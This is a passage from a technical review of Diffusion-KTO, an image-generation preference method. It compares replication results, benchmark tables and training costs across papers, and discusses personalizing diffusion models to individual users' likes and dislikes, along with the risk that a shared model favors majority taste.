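Kang and colleagues couldn't reproduce the released Diffusion-KTO model. Their run scored lower than the released model by 2.3 points on Pick-a-Pic prompts, 4.6 on PartiPrompts and 3.0 on HPS v2 prompts. It also scored below their SFT baseline on all three. They had trained for five times as long as the published run to get better results, which implies that the published length did even worse.

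With a frozen reference model, the retrained Diffusion-KTO beat the retrained Diffusion-DPO by 3 to 5 points. With the additions, Diffusion-DPO scored higher, by 8 points on PartiPrompts. The additions raised Diffusion-DPO's score by 8 to 13 points and Diffusion-KTO's by only 1 to 2.

The comparison slightly favors the pairwise methods, because Kang and colleagues tried three update intervals for them and picked the best, but report only one for Diffusion-KTO. The result still undermines any general claim that single labels work better than pairs. The usual Diffusion-DPO model seems to perform worse because its reference model is never updated, which may explain part of Diffusion-KTO's lead.

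### Can the model tell preferred images from rejected ones?

Kang and colleagues' test of the step reward on 5,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs, in which the released Diffusion-KTO model did little better than chance, covered other models too. Each score is the share of pairs in which a model gave the preferred image the higher step reward:

| Model | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Released Diffusion-DPO | 48.3% |
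| Released Diffusion-KTO | 50.7% |
| SFT on winning images | 50.7% |
| DSPO, another pairwise method | 51.3% |
| Diffusion-DPO with additions | 60.1% |

With 5,000 pairs, the margin of error is about 1.4 points, so Diffusion-KTO, SFT and DSPO are all indistinguishable from guessing. SFT was never trained to avoid rejected images, yet it ranks pairs exactly as well as Diffusion-KTO. This test therefore gives no evidence that the released Diffusion-KTO model learned from its disliked images to tell rejected images from preferred ones.

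This result doesn't show that the disliked images had no effect, because a model can evidently generate better images without being able to rank images it didn't make. Diffusion-DPO trains directly on the difference that this test measures, and its released model did slightly worse than chance. Yet PickScore rated that model's images higher than the original model's 78% of the time.

The test is also noisy. If each image gets a single random noise level, as the notation suggests, the variation between draws could hide a small preference. For example, if the average difference between the two step rewards were 0.05 standard deviations, one draw per pair would rank 52% of pairs correctly. Averaging 100 draws per pair would raise that to 69% if all the variation came from the draws. The actual improvement would be smaller because pairs also differ from one another. Even so, a score near 50%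 on one draw cannot rule out a weak signal. The 60.1% for the improved Diffusion-DPO shows that the test can detect a stronger one.

A perfect score was never possible either, since even people guess Pick-a-Pic users' choices correctly only about two-thirds of the time.

Finally, the two images in a pair share a prompt and often look alike, but Diffusion-KTO never compares them. It could learn that blurred or deformed pictures are bad and still fail to rank two well-made pictures of the same castle.

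Single labels could also teach a model the wrong preference. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* gives the example of a disliked set with too many cats, which might teach a model to avoid cats. In a pairwise method, the preferred and rejected images have the same subject, so the subject's effect largely cancels out. In Diffusion-KTO, it cancels out only if people like and dislike pictures of cats in about the same proportion as other pictures. The paper doesn't test whether this happens.

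A direct way to test what the disliked images contribute would be to train Diffusion-KTO with and without them, keep everything else the same, and use several judges to compare the results. Li and colleagues came closest when they varied the share of liked images, but they reported only PickScore, and the differences were small. None of the later groups repeated the experiment.

### The same pattern in other papers

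Three more papers use Diffusion-KTO as a baseline for a new method. *InPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes how Diffusion-DPO adds noise. It runs the generation process backwards from each training image to find noisy versions from which the model could plausibly have produced that image. *ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to the parts of a picture and the noise levels at which the two images of a pair differ most. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization* introduces Diffusion-DRO, which trains on good images and uses the model's own current outputs as the bad ones.

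All three groups tested on the 3,200 HPS v2 prompts, so their average PickScores can go in one table. Kang and colleagues used 400 prompts from the same benchmark.

| Tested by | Original model | Diffusion-DPO | Diffusion-KTO | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 20.92 | 21.40 | 21.71 | 21.76 |
| Lu and colleagues | 20.73 | 21.30 | 21.58 | 21.65 |
| Diffusion-DRO paper | 20.92 | 21.30 | 21.51 | 21.55 |
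| Xu and colleagues | 20.83 | 21.27 | 21.53 | 21.61 |

Diffusion-KTO scores 0.2 to 0.3 points above Diffusion-DPO in every row, and SFT scores 0.04 to 0.08 above Diffusion-KTO. SFT's lead is negligible, because two runs of the same method can differ by several times as much. Kang and colleagues' own Diffusion-KTO run scored 0.21 below the released model on these prompts.

Diffusion-KTO also scores close to SFT under other judges. On the same prompts, SFT's average ImageReward was 0.65 against 0.64 for Diffusion-KTO in Kang and colleagues' test, 0.76 against 0.75 in the Diffusion-DRO paper, and 0.77 against 0.73 in Xu and colleagues' test. On HPS v2, Diffusion-KTO scored higher than SFT in Lu and colleagues' test (28.3 against 28.0), tied with it in Kang and colleagues', and scored lower in the other two.

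Diffusion-KTO scores clearly higher than Diffusion-DPO on HPS v2 in all four papers. This supports the suspicion that the HPS v2 column in the original paper contained other scores, and that the win claimed in its main text was real.

Kang and colleagues, the Diffusion-DRO team, and Xu and colleagues all used the released Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO models in these comparisons, so the rows are not four independent confirmations. Lu and colleagues don't identify the source of their Diffusion-KTO model, but its scores are close enough to the others that it could be the same one. The agreement shows that the released model's lead doesn't depend on who generates and scores the images, but not that training with the KTO loss would reliably produce such a model again. The one group that retrained it from Stable Diffusion 1.5 got a weaker model.

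The SFT models are more varied. Kang and colleagues and the Diffusion-DRO team each trained their own, and Xu and colleagues downloaded a third. The tie between SFT and Diffusion-KTO therefore holds for at least three different SFT models.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether images contain what the prompt describes. GenEval is a set of 553 prompts that specify particular objects, numbers, colors and positions, and an object detector helps check the results. T2I-CompBench tests similar skills with 300 prompts in each category. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the averages below each cover six categories.

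| Model | GenEval | T2I-CompBench |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.438 | 0.339 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.459 | 0.352 |
| Diffusion-KTO | 0.488 | 0.389 |
| SFT on winning images | 0.488 | 0.387 |

Diffusion-KTO follows prompts better than Diffusion-DPO on both benchmarks, although the two nearly tied on CLIP in the original paper. The improvement is in drawing two requested objects together, counting, and color. Scores for placing one object correctly relative to another remained very low, at 0.055 for Diffusion-KTO and 0.050 for the original model. SFT matches Diffusion-KTO on these benchmarks too, so the better prompt-following doesn't require disliked images.

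### Diffusion-KTO after SFT

SFT and preference training need not be rivals. In language models, trainers usually do SFT first and preference training second. The Diffusion-DRO team tried this order with images. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a small set of good images, then continued from that model with the official programs for Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO. The average scores on the 3,200 HPS v2 prompts were:

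| Training | PickScore | HPS v2 | Aesthetics | CLIP | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 21.55 | 28.74 | 6.65 | 0.3415 | 0.755 |
| SFT, then Diffusion-KTO | 21.56 | 28.74 | 6.64 | 0.3416 | 0.756 |
| SFT, then Diffusion-DPO | 21.66 | 28.77 | 6.64 | 0.3454 | 0.800 |
| Released Diffusion-KTO | 21.51 | 28.57 | 6.47 | 0.3579 | 0.753 |

Diffusion-KTO added almost nothing to SFT, while Diffusion-DPO added a little. On the 500 Pick-a-Pic test prompts, Diffusion-KTO again raised PickScore by only 0.01 (from 21.24 to 21.25), and Diffusion-DPO raised it by 0.07.

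Scores from every judge were nearly the same before and after the Diffusion-KTO stage, even on CLIP, where the released Diffusion-KTO model is much stronger. Training on hundreds of thousands of ordinary Pick-a-Pic images should have moved some score, even if only downward, so this stage probably changed the model very little. It may have been too short or its learning rate too low, but the paper doesn't give the settings. The result is therefore weak evidence that SFT leaves nothing for a well-tuned Diffusion-KTO stage to add.

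This SFT model is also not a control for training on images that users liked, because its training images were the 500 that HPS v2 scored highest in the Pick-a-Pic training set, regardless of what users chose. HPS v2 was itself trained on human choices, so selecting by its scores indirectly used that data too. The team also chose the SFT checkpoint with the best PickScore on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts, which inflates its result on that measure. With these advantages, 500 images were enough for the SFT model to match the released Diffusion-KTO model on PickScore and ImageReward. But its images matched their prompts less closely, with a CLIP score below even the original model's 0.3532.

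Xu and colleagues report a result that conflicts with the small gain from Diffusion-DPO after SFT. For a controlled comparison with their own method, they ran Diffusion-DPO three times for 500 updates, by their description starting each run from the downloaded SFT model. That model had an average ImageReward of 0.64 on Pick-a-Pic prompts. After Diffusion-DPO the average was 0.25, so Diffusion-DPO would have undone most of the gain from SFT. But the released Diffusion-DPO model, which started from plain Stable Diffusion 1.5, also scores 0.25, so the controlled runs may have started there too.

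The Diffusion-DRO team collected the only human judgments in these four papers that involve Diffusion-KTO. For each comparison, they drew 60 prompts, asked for 35 responses per prompt, and took the majority vote. Diffusion-DRO won 40 of 60 prompts against SFT followed by Diffusion-KTO, and 34 of 60 against SFT followed by Diffusion-DPO. People may have liked the Diffusion-DPO version better, but with 60 prompts a difference of six could easily be chance, and the two comparisons used different prompts. None of these papers had people compare Diffusion-KTO directly with Diffusion-DPO or SFT, so the original study remains the main human evidence.

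### How much training the released model had

Lu and colleagues report that their own training on Stable Diffusion 1.5 took 57.6 GPU-hours on NVIDIA H800 cards and was 18.4 times faster than Diffusion-KTO, which implies about 1,060 GPU-hours for Diffusion-KTO. They give 204.8 GPU-hours for Diffusion-DPO.

The published recipe can't account for such a figure. Lu and colleagues' method uses 400 updates of 1,024 pairs, or about 819,000 images, and needs extra passes through the network to run the generation process backwards. Diffusion-KTO's 80,000 draws are about a tenth as many and need no extra passes. At the same speed, they would take less than 6 GPU-hours, and the 320,000 draws implied by the preprint would take less than 23. Lu and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at their figure for Diffusion-KTO.

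Their figure could be wrong, but it fits with what two other groups found. Kang and colleagues trained for five times the published number of updates and still fell short, and the official program barely changed the Diffusion-DRO team's SFT model. All three results would make sense if the released weights came from a much longer run, or one with larger batches, than the paper describes. The gap in training data between the released model and the SFT model would then be smaller than it seems. Training with the published settings will probably produce a weaker model than the one in these tables.

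### Larger base models

Every Diffusion-KTO result in these four papers is on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022. All but the Diffusion-DRO paper also test Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), but without Diffusion-KTO. Kang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues instead include MaPO, a preference method that needs no reference model. Lu and colleagues attribute the omission to Diffusion-KTO's computing demands. This is doubtful because a Diffusion-KTO update needs the same two networks as a Diffusion-DPO update, and all three groups tested Diffusion-DPO on SDXL.

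The SFT results on SDXL suggest a more serious obstacle. These are average PickScores on Pick-a-Pic prompts:

| Model | Lu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original SDXL | 22.16 | 21.87 |
| SFT | 21.00 | 21.48 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 22.63 | 22.26 |

SFT makes Stable Diffusion 1.5 much better but makes SDXL worse. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the training images, which are better than Stable Diffusion 1.5's own output but worse than SDXL's. Training SDXL to imitate even the preferred images therefore lowers the quality of its output. Diffusion-DPO still improves SDXL because it learns from the difference between two images, neither of which has to be better than what the model already generates.

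With a liked share of 80%, Diffusion-KTO lies between the two, because it combines ordinary denoising training with a comparison of liked and disliked images. The denoising training probably explains much of its success on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where its scores are very close to SFT's. On SDXL, the same training would pull the model toward worse pictures.

A liked share of 50% would remove that pull at the start, and liked images better than SDXL's own would turn it into an advantage. Neither remedy appears in these papers. The gains that Li and colleagues measured on Stable Diffusion 2.1 don't settle the matter, because Pick-a-Pic contains images generated by that model as well as better ones. For a strong current generator, the source of the liked images may matter more than the choice between the KTO loss and SFT.

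## Training on one person's likes and dislikes

Single labels suit personal feedback because people who use an image generator type different prompts, see images one after another, and can mark each as liked or disliked when it appears. To make a comparison, they would need a second image for the same prompt and would have to study both. Li and colleagues expect users to avoid that task and propose Diffusion-KTO as a way to fit a model to one user's taste.

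A user's behavior can sometimes replace explicit labels. *Premier* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists clicks, downloads and favorites as signs of what a user likes. KTO needs both likes and dislikes, but these signs rarely reveal dislikes, since a user may ignore an image without disliking it.

There appears to be no published test of Diffusion-KTO on a real individual's ratings. The thesis *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (October 2025) still listed fine-tuning on a user's own interactions as future work, with personalized playlist covers as an example.

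### Two simulated users

Li and colleagues simulated two users with rules that labeled images from the Pick-a-Pic v2 training set. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on each set of labels, with the same settings as in their main run.

One simulated user likes red. Li and colleagues boosted the red channel of images from the dataset and used the altered copies as liked images and the originals as disliked ones. They measured redness as the average intensity of the red channel minus the average intensity of all channels, so a gray image has a redness of zero. The other simulated user likes any image that the LAION Aesthetics predictor rates 7 or higher and dislikes the rest. For this user, they used the aesthetics score as the measure.

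The team plotted both measures over the course of training and showed sample images. The first model made pictures redder with little change to their content. The second added finer detail, colors and textures. The team did not collect human ratings or compare the results with other training methods. Fine-tuning on the reddened images alone might have worked as well, because they all display the preference.

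The experiments show that the loss can pick up a consistent rule from a large dataset. They don't show that a few dozen real ratings would be enough, for several reasons:

- The main run made at least 80,000 image draws. A person who spent five seconds on each of 80,000 images would need 111 hours.
- Every reddened image has an original with the same content and prompt, so redness is the only difference between the two classes. A real user's liked and disliked images differ in subject, layout, style and quality all at once.
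- The rules never make mistakes or change their minds.
- The aesthetics predictor estimates how people in general would rate a picture, so a user who follows it has close to average taste.

Chance patterns are a much greater problem in small datasets. Suppose a user likes 30 images and dislikes 30, and half of all images have some irrelevant feature, such as a window. By chance, the share of images with a window will differ between the two groups by 25 percentage points or more about 5% of the time. With a hundred irrelevant features, about five will look like strong preferences. With the 928,000 images of the full dataset, the gap that chance would exceed 5% of the time is about a quarter of a percentage point.

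Pick-a-Pic would allow a more realistic test because its records include user IDs, and the 6,394 users in the original paper gave an average of about 150 rankings each. Researchers could turn one person's choices into labels, train on most of them, and check the model against the rest.

### Learning to fold clothes from 60 demonstrations

The closest test with scarce data is a clothes-folding study that used diffusion models to turn camera images into robot arm movements. The robots folded three types of garment, which the paper calls trousers, sleeves and T-shirt, in three styles each, making nine tasks. For each task, Moletta and colleagues used 60 demonstrations of the wanted style as liked examples and 60 of another style as disliked examples. They trained the reference model on 100 demonstrations of the remaining style.

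They compared five ways of training. Plain training used only the liked demonstrations. DPO and KTO were the diffusion versions of those losses. Relative Preference Optimization (RPO) compares each liked demonstration with every disliked one in the batch and gives more weight to pairs whose camera images look alike. The team's own method, RKO, adds similarity weights to the KTO loss. For liked example $i$ and disliked example $j$, with $\cos_{ij}$ for the similarity of their image encodings, the pair's weight is

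$$\omega_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\cos_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{j'}\exp(\cos_{ij'}/\tau)}, \qquad \tau = 0.15$$

RKO multiplies the utility of liked example $i$ by $1+\max_j \omega_{ij}$ and the utility of disliked example $j$ by $\sum_i \omega_{ij}$, after rescaling these factors to average 1. This is meant to focus training on liked and disliked examples that are easy to confuse.

The formula achieves this only in part, because the weights depend only on the differences between similarities. If a batch has two disliked examples, a liked example with similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 to them gets pair weights of 0.88 and 0.12. A liked example with similarities of 0.3 and 0.0 gets the same weights, although it resembles neither.

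Moletta and colleagues ran each trained model ten times per task and scored it from 0 to 1 for picking up and placing the cloth correctly. The table gives the mean scores.

| Task | Plain training | DPO | RPO | KTO | RKO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trousers, style 1 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Trousers, style 2 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Trousers, style 3 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
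| Sleeves, style 1 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Sleeves, style 2 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Sleeves, style 3 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| T-shirt, style 1 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| T-shirt, style 2 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| T-shirt, style 3 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

KTO beat plain training on eight tasks and beat DPO on seven. The paper's claim that preference methods outperform plain training on every task holds only for RKO. DPO scored lower than plain training on four tasks, RPO on two and KTO on one.

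Results on single tasks are unreliable, because scores typically varied by about 0.3 from run to run. Averaged over all nine tasks, KTO's lead over plain training is 0.10, with a margin of error of about 0.10. Its lead over DPO is 0.11, with a margin of about 0.09. RKO's lead over KTO could easily be due to chance. These margins don't include variation between training runs.

The team also varied the number of liked demonstrations from 20 to 95 on two tasks. RKO mostly did better than plain training. But on the trousers task, it did worst of all the methods with 20 demonstrations, the number closest to what a casual user might provide. Moletta and colleagues suspect that having so few liked and disliked examples caused this. On the sleeves task, KTO beat RKO at 35 and 65 demonstrations.

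KTO scored higher on average than plain training in this study, which is encouraging for its use on small datasets. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Li and colleagues also found that Diffusion-KTO did better than plain fine-tuning, but Kang and colleagues later found that the two performed about equally well. However, 60 demonstrations contain far more information than 60 clicks, because each lasts about 25 seconds and records how to perform the task correctly, moment by moment. The labels were also clean, because the disliked demonstrations were competent folds in a consistently different style. The methods may not have had identical data, either. Moletta and colleagues say that the liked demonstrations were the same for all methods, but also that they collected the last 20 by running each policy and having a person take over.

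### Practical difficulties with one user

**Overfitting.** With 30 liked and 30 disliked images, training with Diffusion-KTO's published settings would draw each liked image more than 2,000 times. The sigmoid might help here, because an image nearly stops affecting the model once the model's error on it has fallen by about 1%. Plain fine-tuning has no such limit. But the sigmoid works the same way whether the model has learned the user's taste or just the particular pictures.

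Wang, Wei and colleagues trained a LoRA, a set of small matrices added to a frozen model, for the image generator FLUX.1-dev on just eight liked images per user, using the ordinary denoising loss. ViPer, an automatic judge given examples of what a user likes and dislikes, scored the resulting images at 0.71, compared with 0.40 for the original model. But the match to the prompt, measured by CLIP, fell from 0.309 to 0.301. Given a prompt for three airplanes, the model drew two.

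Some users are stricter than others about which images they like. Suppose two users rank images in exactly the same order, but one likes the best 70% and the other only the best 20%. Their labels conflict on half of the images. If users give ratings instead, setting a separate threshold between liked and disliked for each user, such as that user's median rating, would remove this conflict.

Training a separate model for each user also avoids the conflict, but the user's strictness then affects the balance between liked and disliked images. A user who likes one image in twenty supplies only five liked images in 100 ratings. If liked images made up 80% of the training samples, all of those samples would come from the same five images.

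KTO uses one reference point for all examples in a batch. If a model serves several users and a batch mixes their images, the reference point is an average over those users. For example, if the correct reference point is 2 for one user and 0 for another, the batch might use 1. An image that is average for the first user then counts as a gain, while one that is average for the second counts as a loss. The effect on training is modest, as with other small errors in the reference point. Using images from only one user in each batch would avoid the error.

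The shape of the utility curve may also differ between people. Li and colleagues acknowledge this but chose one curve for everybody. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave open how to find the best loss for each individual.

Storing a full copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5's denoising network for each user would take about 1.7 gigabytes, because the network has about 860 million weights at 16-bit precision. The LoRA in the *Premier* experiments takes 10.7 megabytes per user and 1.2 hours of training on one graphics card. For a million users, the LoRAs would take 10.7 terabytes of storage and 1.2 million GPU-hours of training. A LoRA could also be trained with the KTO loss, but each update would need an extra pass through the network for the reference model.

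### Learning from many users at once

Other designs train on data from many people first, so a new user needs to supply only enough information to be placed among them.

*Premier* represents each user by an *embedding*, a list of numbers that the system learns from the images the user liked. Small networks called adapters combine the embedding with the prompt and adjust the image generator, whose weights stay frozen. Wang, Wei and colleagues trained the adapters and embeddings on 1,000 users with 40 to 80 liked images each. For a new user with eight liked images, *Premier* mixes the existing embeddings and trains only the proportions of the mix. Mixing worked better than training a new embedding when the user had fewer than eight liked images, but a new embedding scored higher with longer histories of liked images.

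With only the ordinary denoising loss, the adapters learned general preferences and made similar pictures for everyone, so the team added a loss that pushes the adjustments for different users apart. Without this added loss, the ViPer score fell from 0.69 to 0.45. The full system came close to the separate LoRAs on this score (0.69 against 0.71) and matched prompts better (0.318 against 0.301). It stores 61 kilobytes per user, plus 1.8 gigabytes of shared adapters, so it takes less space than separate LoRAs once there are about 170 users.

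The method depends on data from many other users. With 100 training users instead of 1,000, the ViPer score on 20 test users fell from 0.70 to 0.50. The method's advantage was small on PIP, another dataset of user histories, where it scored 0.720, compared with 0.715 for the best competing method.

*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe et al., 2026) introduces PAMELA, a dataset of about 70,000 ratings from 199 people. They rated one image at a time on a slider from bad to excellent. Fifteen people rated each of the 5,077 images, which were made with the recent generators Flux 2 and Nano Banana. The team trained a predictor that takes an image, its prompt, and information about the user, including age, gender and a learned embedding. For a new user, it uses 15 rated images to find the five most similar known users and blends their embeddings.

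For new users, the predictor put 66.3% of image pairs in the right order, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, the best general judge. Personal taste matters most on pairs that two people rank in opposite orders, where a general judge can do no better than 50%. On those pairs, the predictor was right 61.4% of the time for known users but only 55.2% for new ones, so fifteen ratings reveal only a little about a person's taste.

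Maerten and colleagues then used the predictor to steer image generation. A language model wrote 20 variations of a prompt, the predictor chose the best resulting image, and the process repeated up to five times. In 7,650 comparisons, images tailored to the viewer scored 1065 on an Elo scale, images tailored to someone else 1038, and images from the original prompt 1016. On the usual Elo scale, viewers would prefer an image tailored to them over one tailored to someone else about 54% of the time. The study covered only six target users, all from the training data.

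Dunlop, Zheng and colleagues (2025) personalized the editing of existing pictures in *Personalized Image Editing in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collaborative Direct Preference Optimization*. They invented 3,000 users with detailed likes and dislikes and linked each to attributes such as "neon colors" in a graph. When a user prefers one edit to another, the training loss also applies that preference, at a lower weight, to the three users with the most similar tastes. A new user needs to provide only a list of liked and disliked attributes, but gets generic edits if no similar users exist.

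The collaborative DPO loss trains a language model that writes editing instructions, and a separate image model, which the loss leaves unchanged, carries them out. Fifty crowd workers read descriptions of ten invented users and judged which of three edits each user would prefer. They chose the collaborative version 61.6% of the time, against 21.0% for ordinary DPO and 17.4% for a version with separate user embeddings. In a smaller study, ten real people chose their likes and dislikes from a list of 45 concepts and rated the match to their taste at 4.6 out of 5. A concept chosen from a list, such as "rainbow", is much easier to learn from than an unexplained like, so these results don't transfer directly to single labels.

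None of these three systems uses a KTO loss:

| System | What a new user supplies | What learns the user's taste | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAMELA | 15 rated images | A predictor that guides prompt rewriting | Squared error of the predicted rating |
| *Premier* | 8 liked images | An embedding that adjusts the image generator | Flow-matching loss |
| Collaborative DPO | Liked and disliked attributes | A language model that writes editing instructions | DPO |

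The same is true of some related systems. According to the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* (PPD) derives a user embedding from a few comparisons, feeds it into the image generator, and fine-tunes the generator with a DPO loss. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) uses a personal judge to choose between images and trains a prompt-writing model on the choices, also with DPO. A KTO loss would probably be easiest to use in PPD, which already trains the generator with a preference loss for each user.

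*Premier* also learns without disliked images. Mo, Ba and colleagues (2025), in *Learning User Preferences for Image Generation Models*, argue that dislikes help to define a person's taste, and they train a predictor on both likes and dislikes. The PAMELA ratings could be used to test whether dislikes also help in Diffusion-KTO. Each user rated 365 images on average, one at a time, so a threshold for each user would turn each rating into the liked or disliked label that KTO needs.

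### Whose taste a shared model learns

If everyone's labels go into one model, KTO favors the majority's taste. Suppose 70% of users like saturated colors and dislike muted ones, and the other 30% have the opposite taste. With equal class weights and equal numbers of labels from each user, training pushes the model toward saturated colors, so the minority gets pictures it dislikes, even if its feedback was consistent. If a minority of users supplies most of the labels, training may favor that minority's taste instead.

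Ethayarajh and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They add that the people who provide feedback may not represent the population, and that the models people use also shape their preferences, so a widely used model trained on majority taste could make tastes more uniform. They suggest taking advantage of cheap single labels by collecting more feedback from under-represented groups and serving different models to different users, but they did not test this.

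Maerten and colleagues found a possible example of such a bias. When they steered images toward the predicted taste of different age groups, the versions for younger users had more saturated colors. They conclude that general judges, which tend to score saturated images higher, have learned the taste of the groups that dominated their training data. The evidence comes from the predictor's output for sample prompts, so viewers in each age group would need to confirm it.

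Dunlop and colleagues warn that personal models, by contrast, can create "filter bubbles" in which users see only the styles they already like. A compromise would be to train one model for each group of people with similar tastes. Each person would then need to supply fewer labels, but the model would again favor the majority's taste over that of anyone who differed from the rest of the group.
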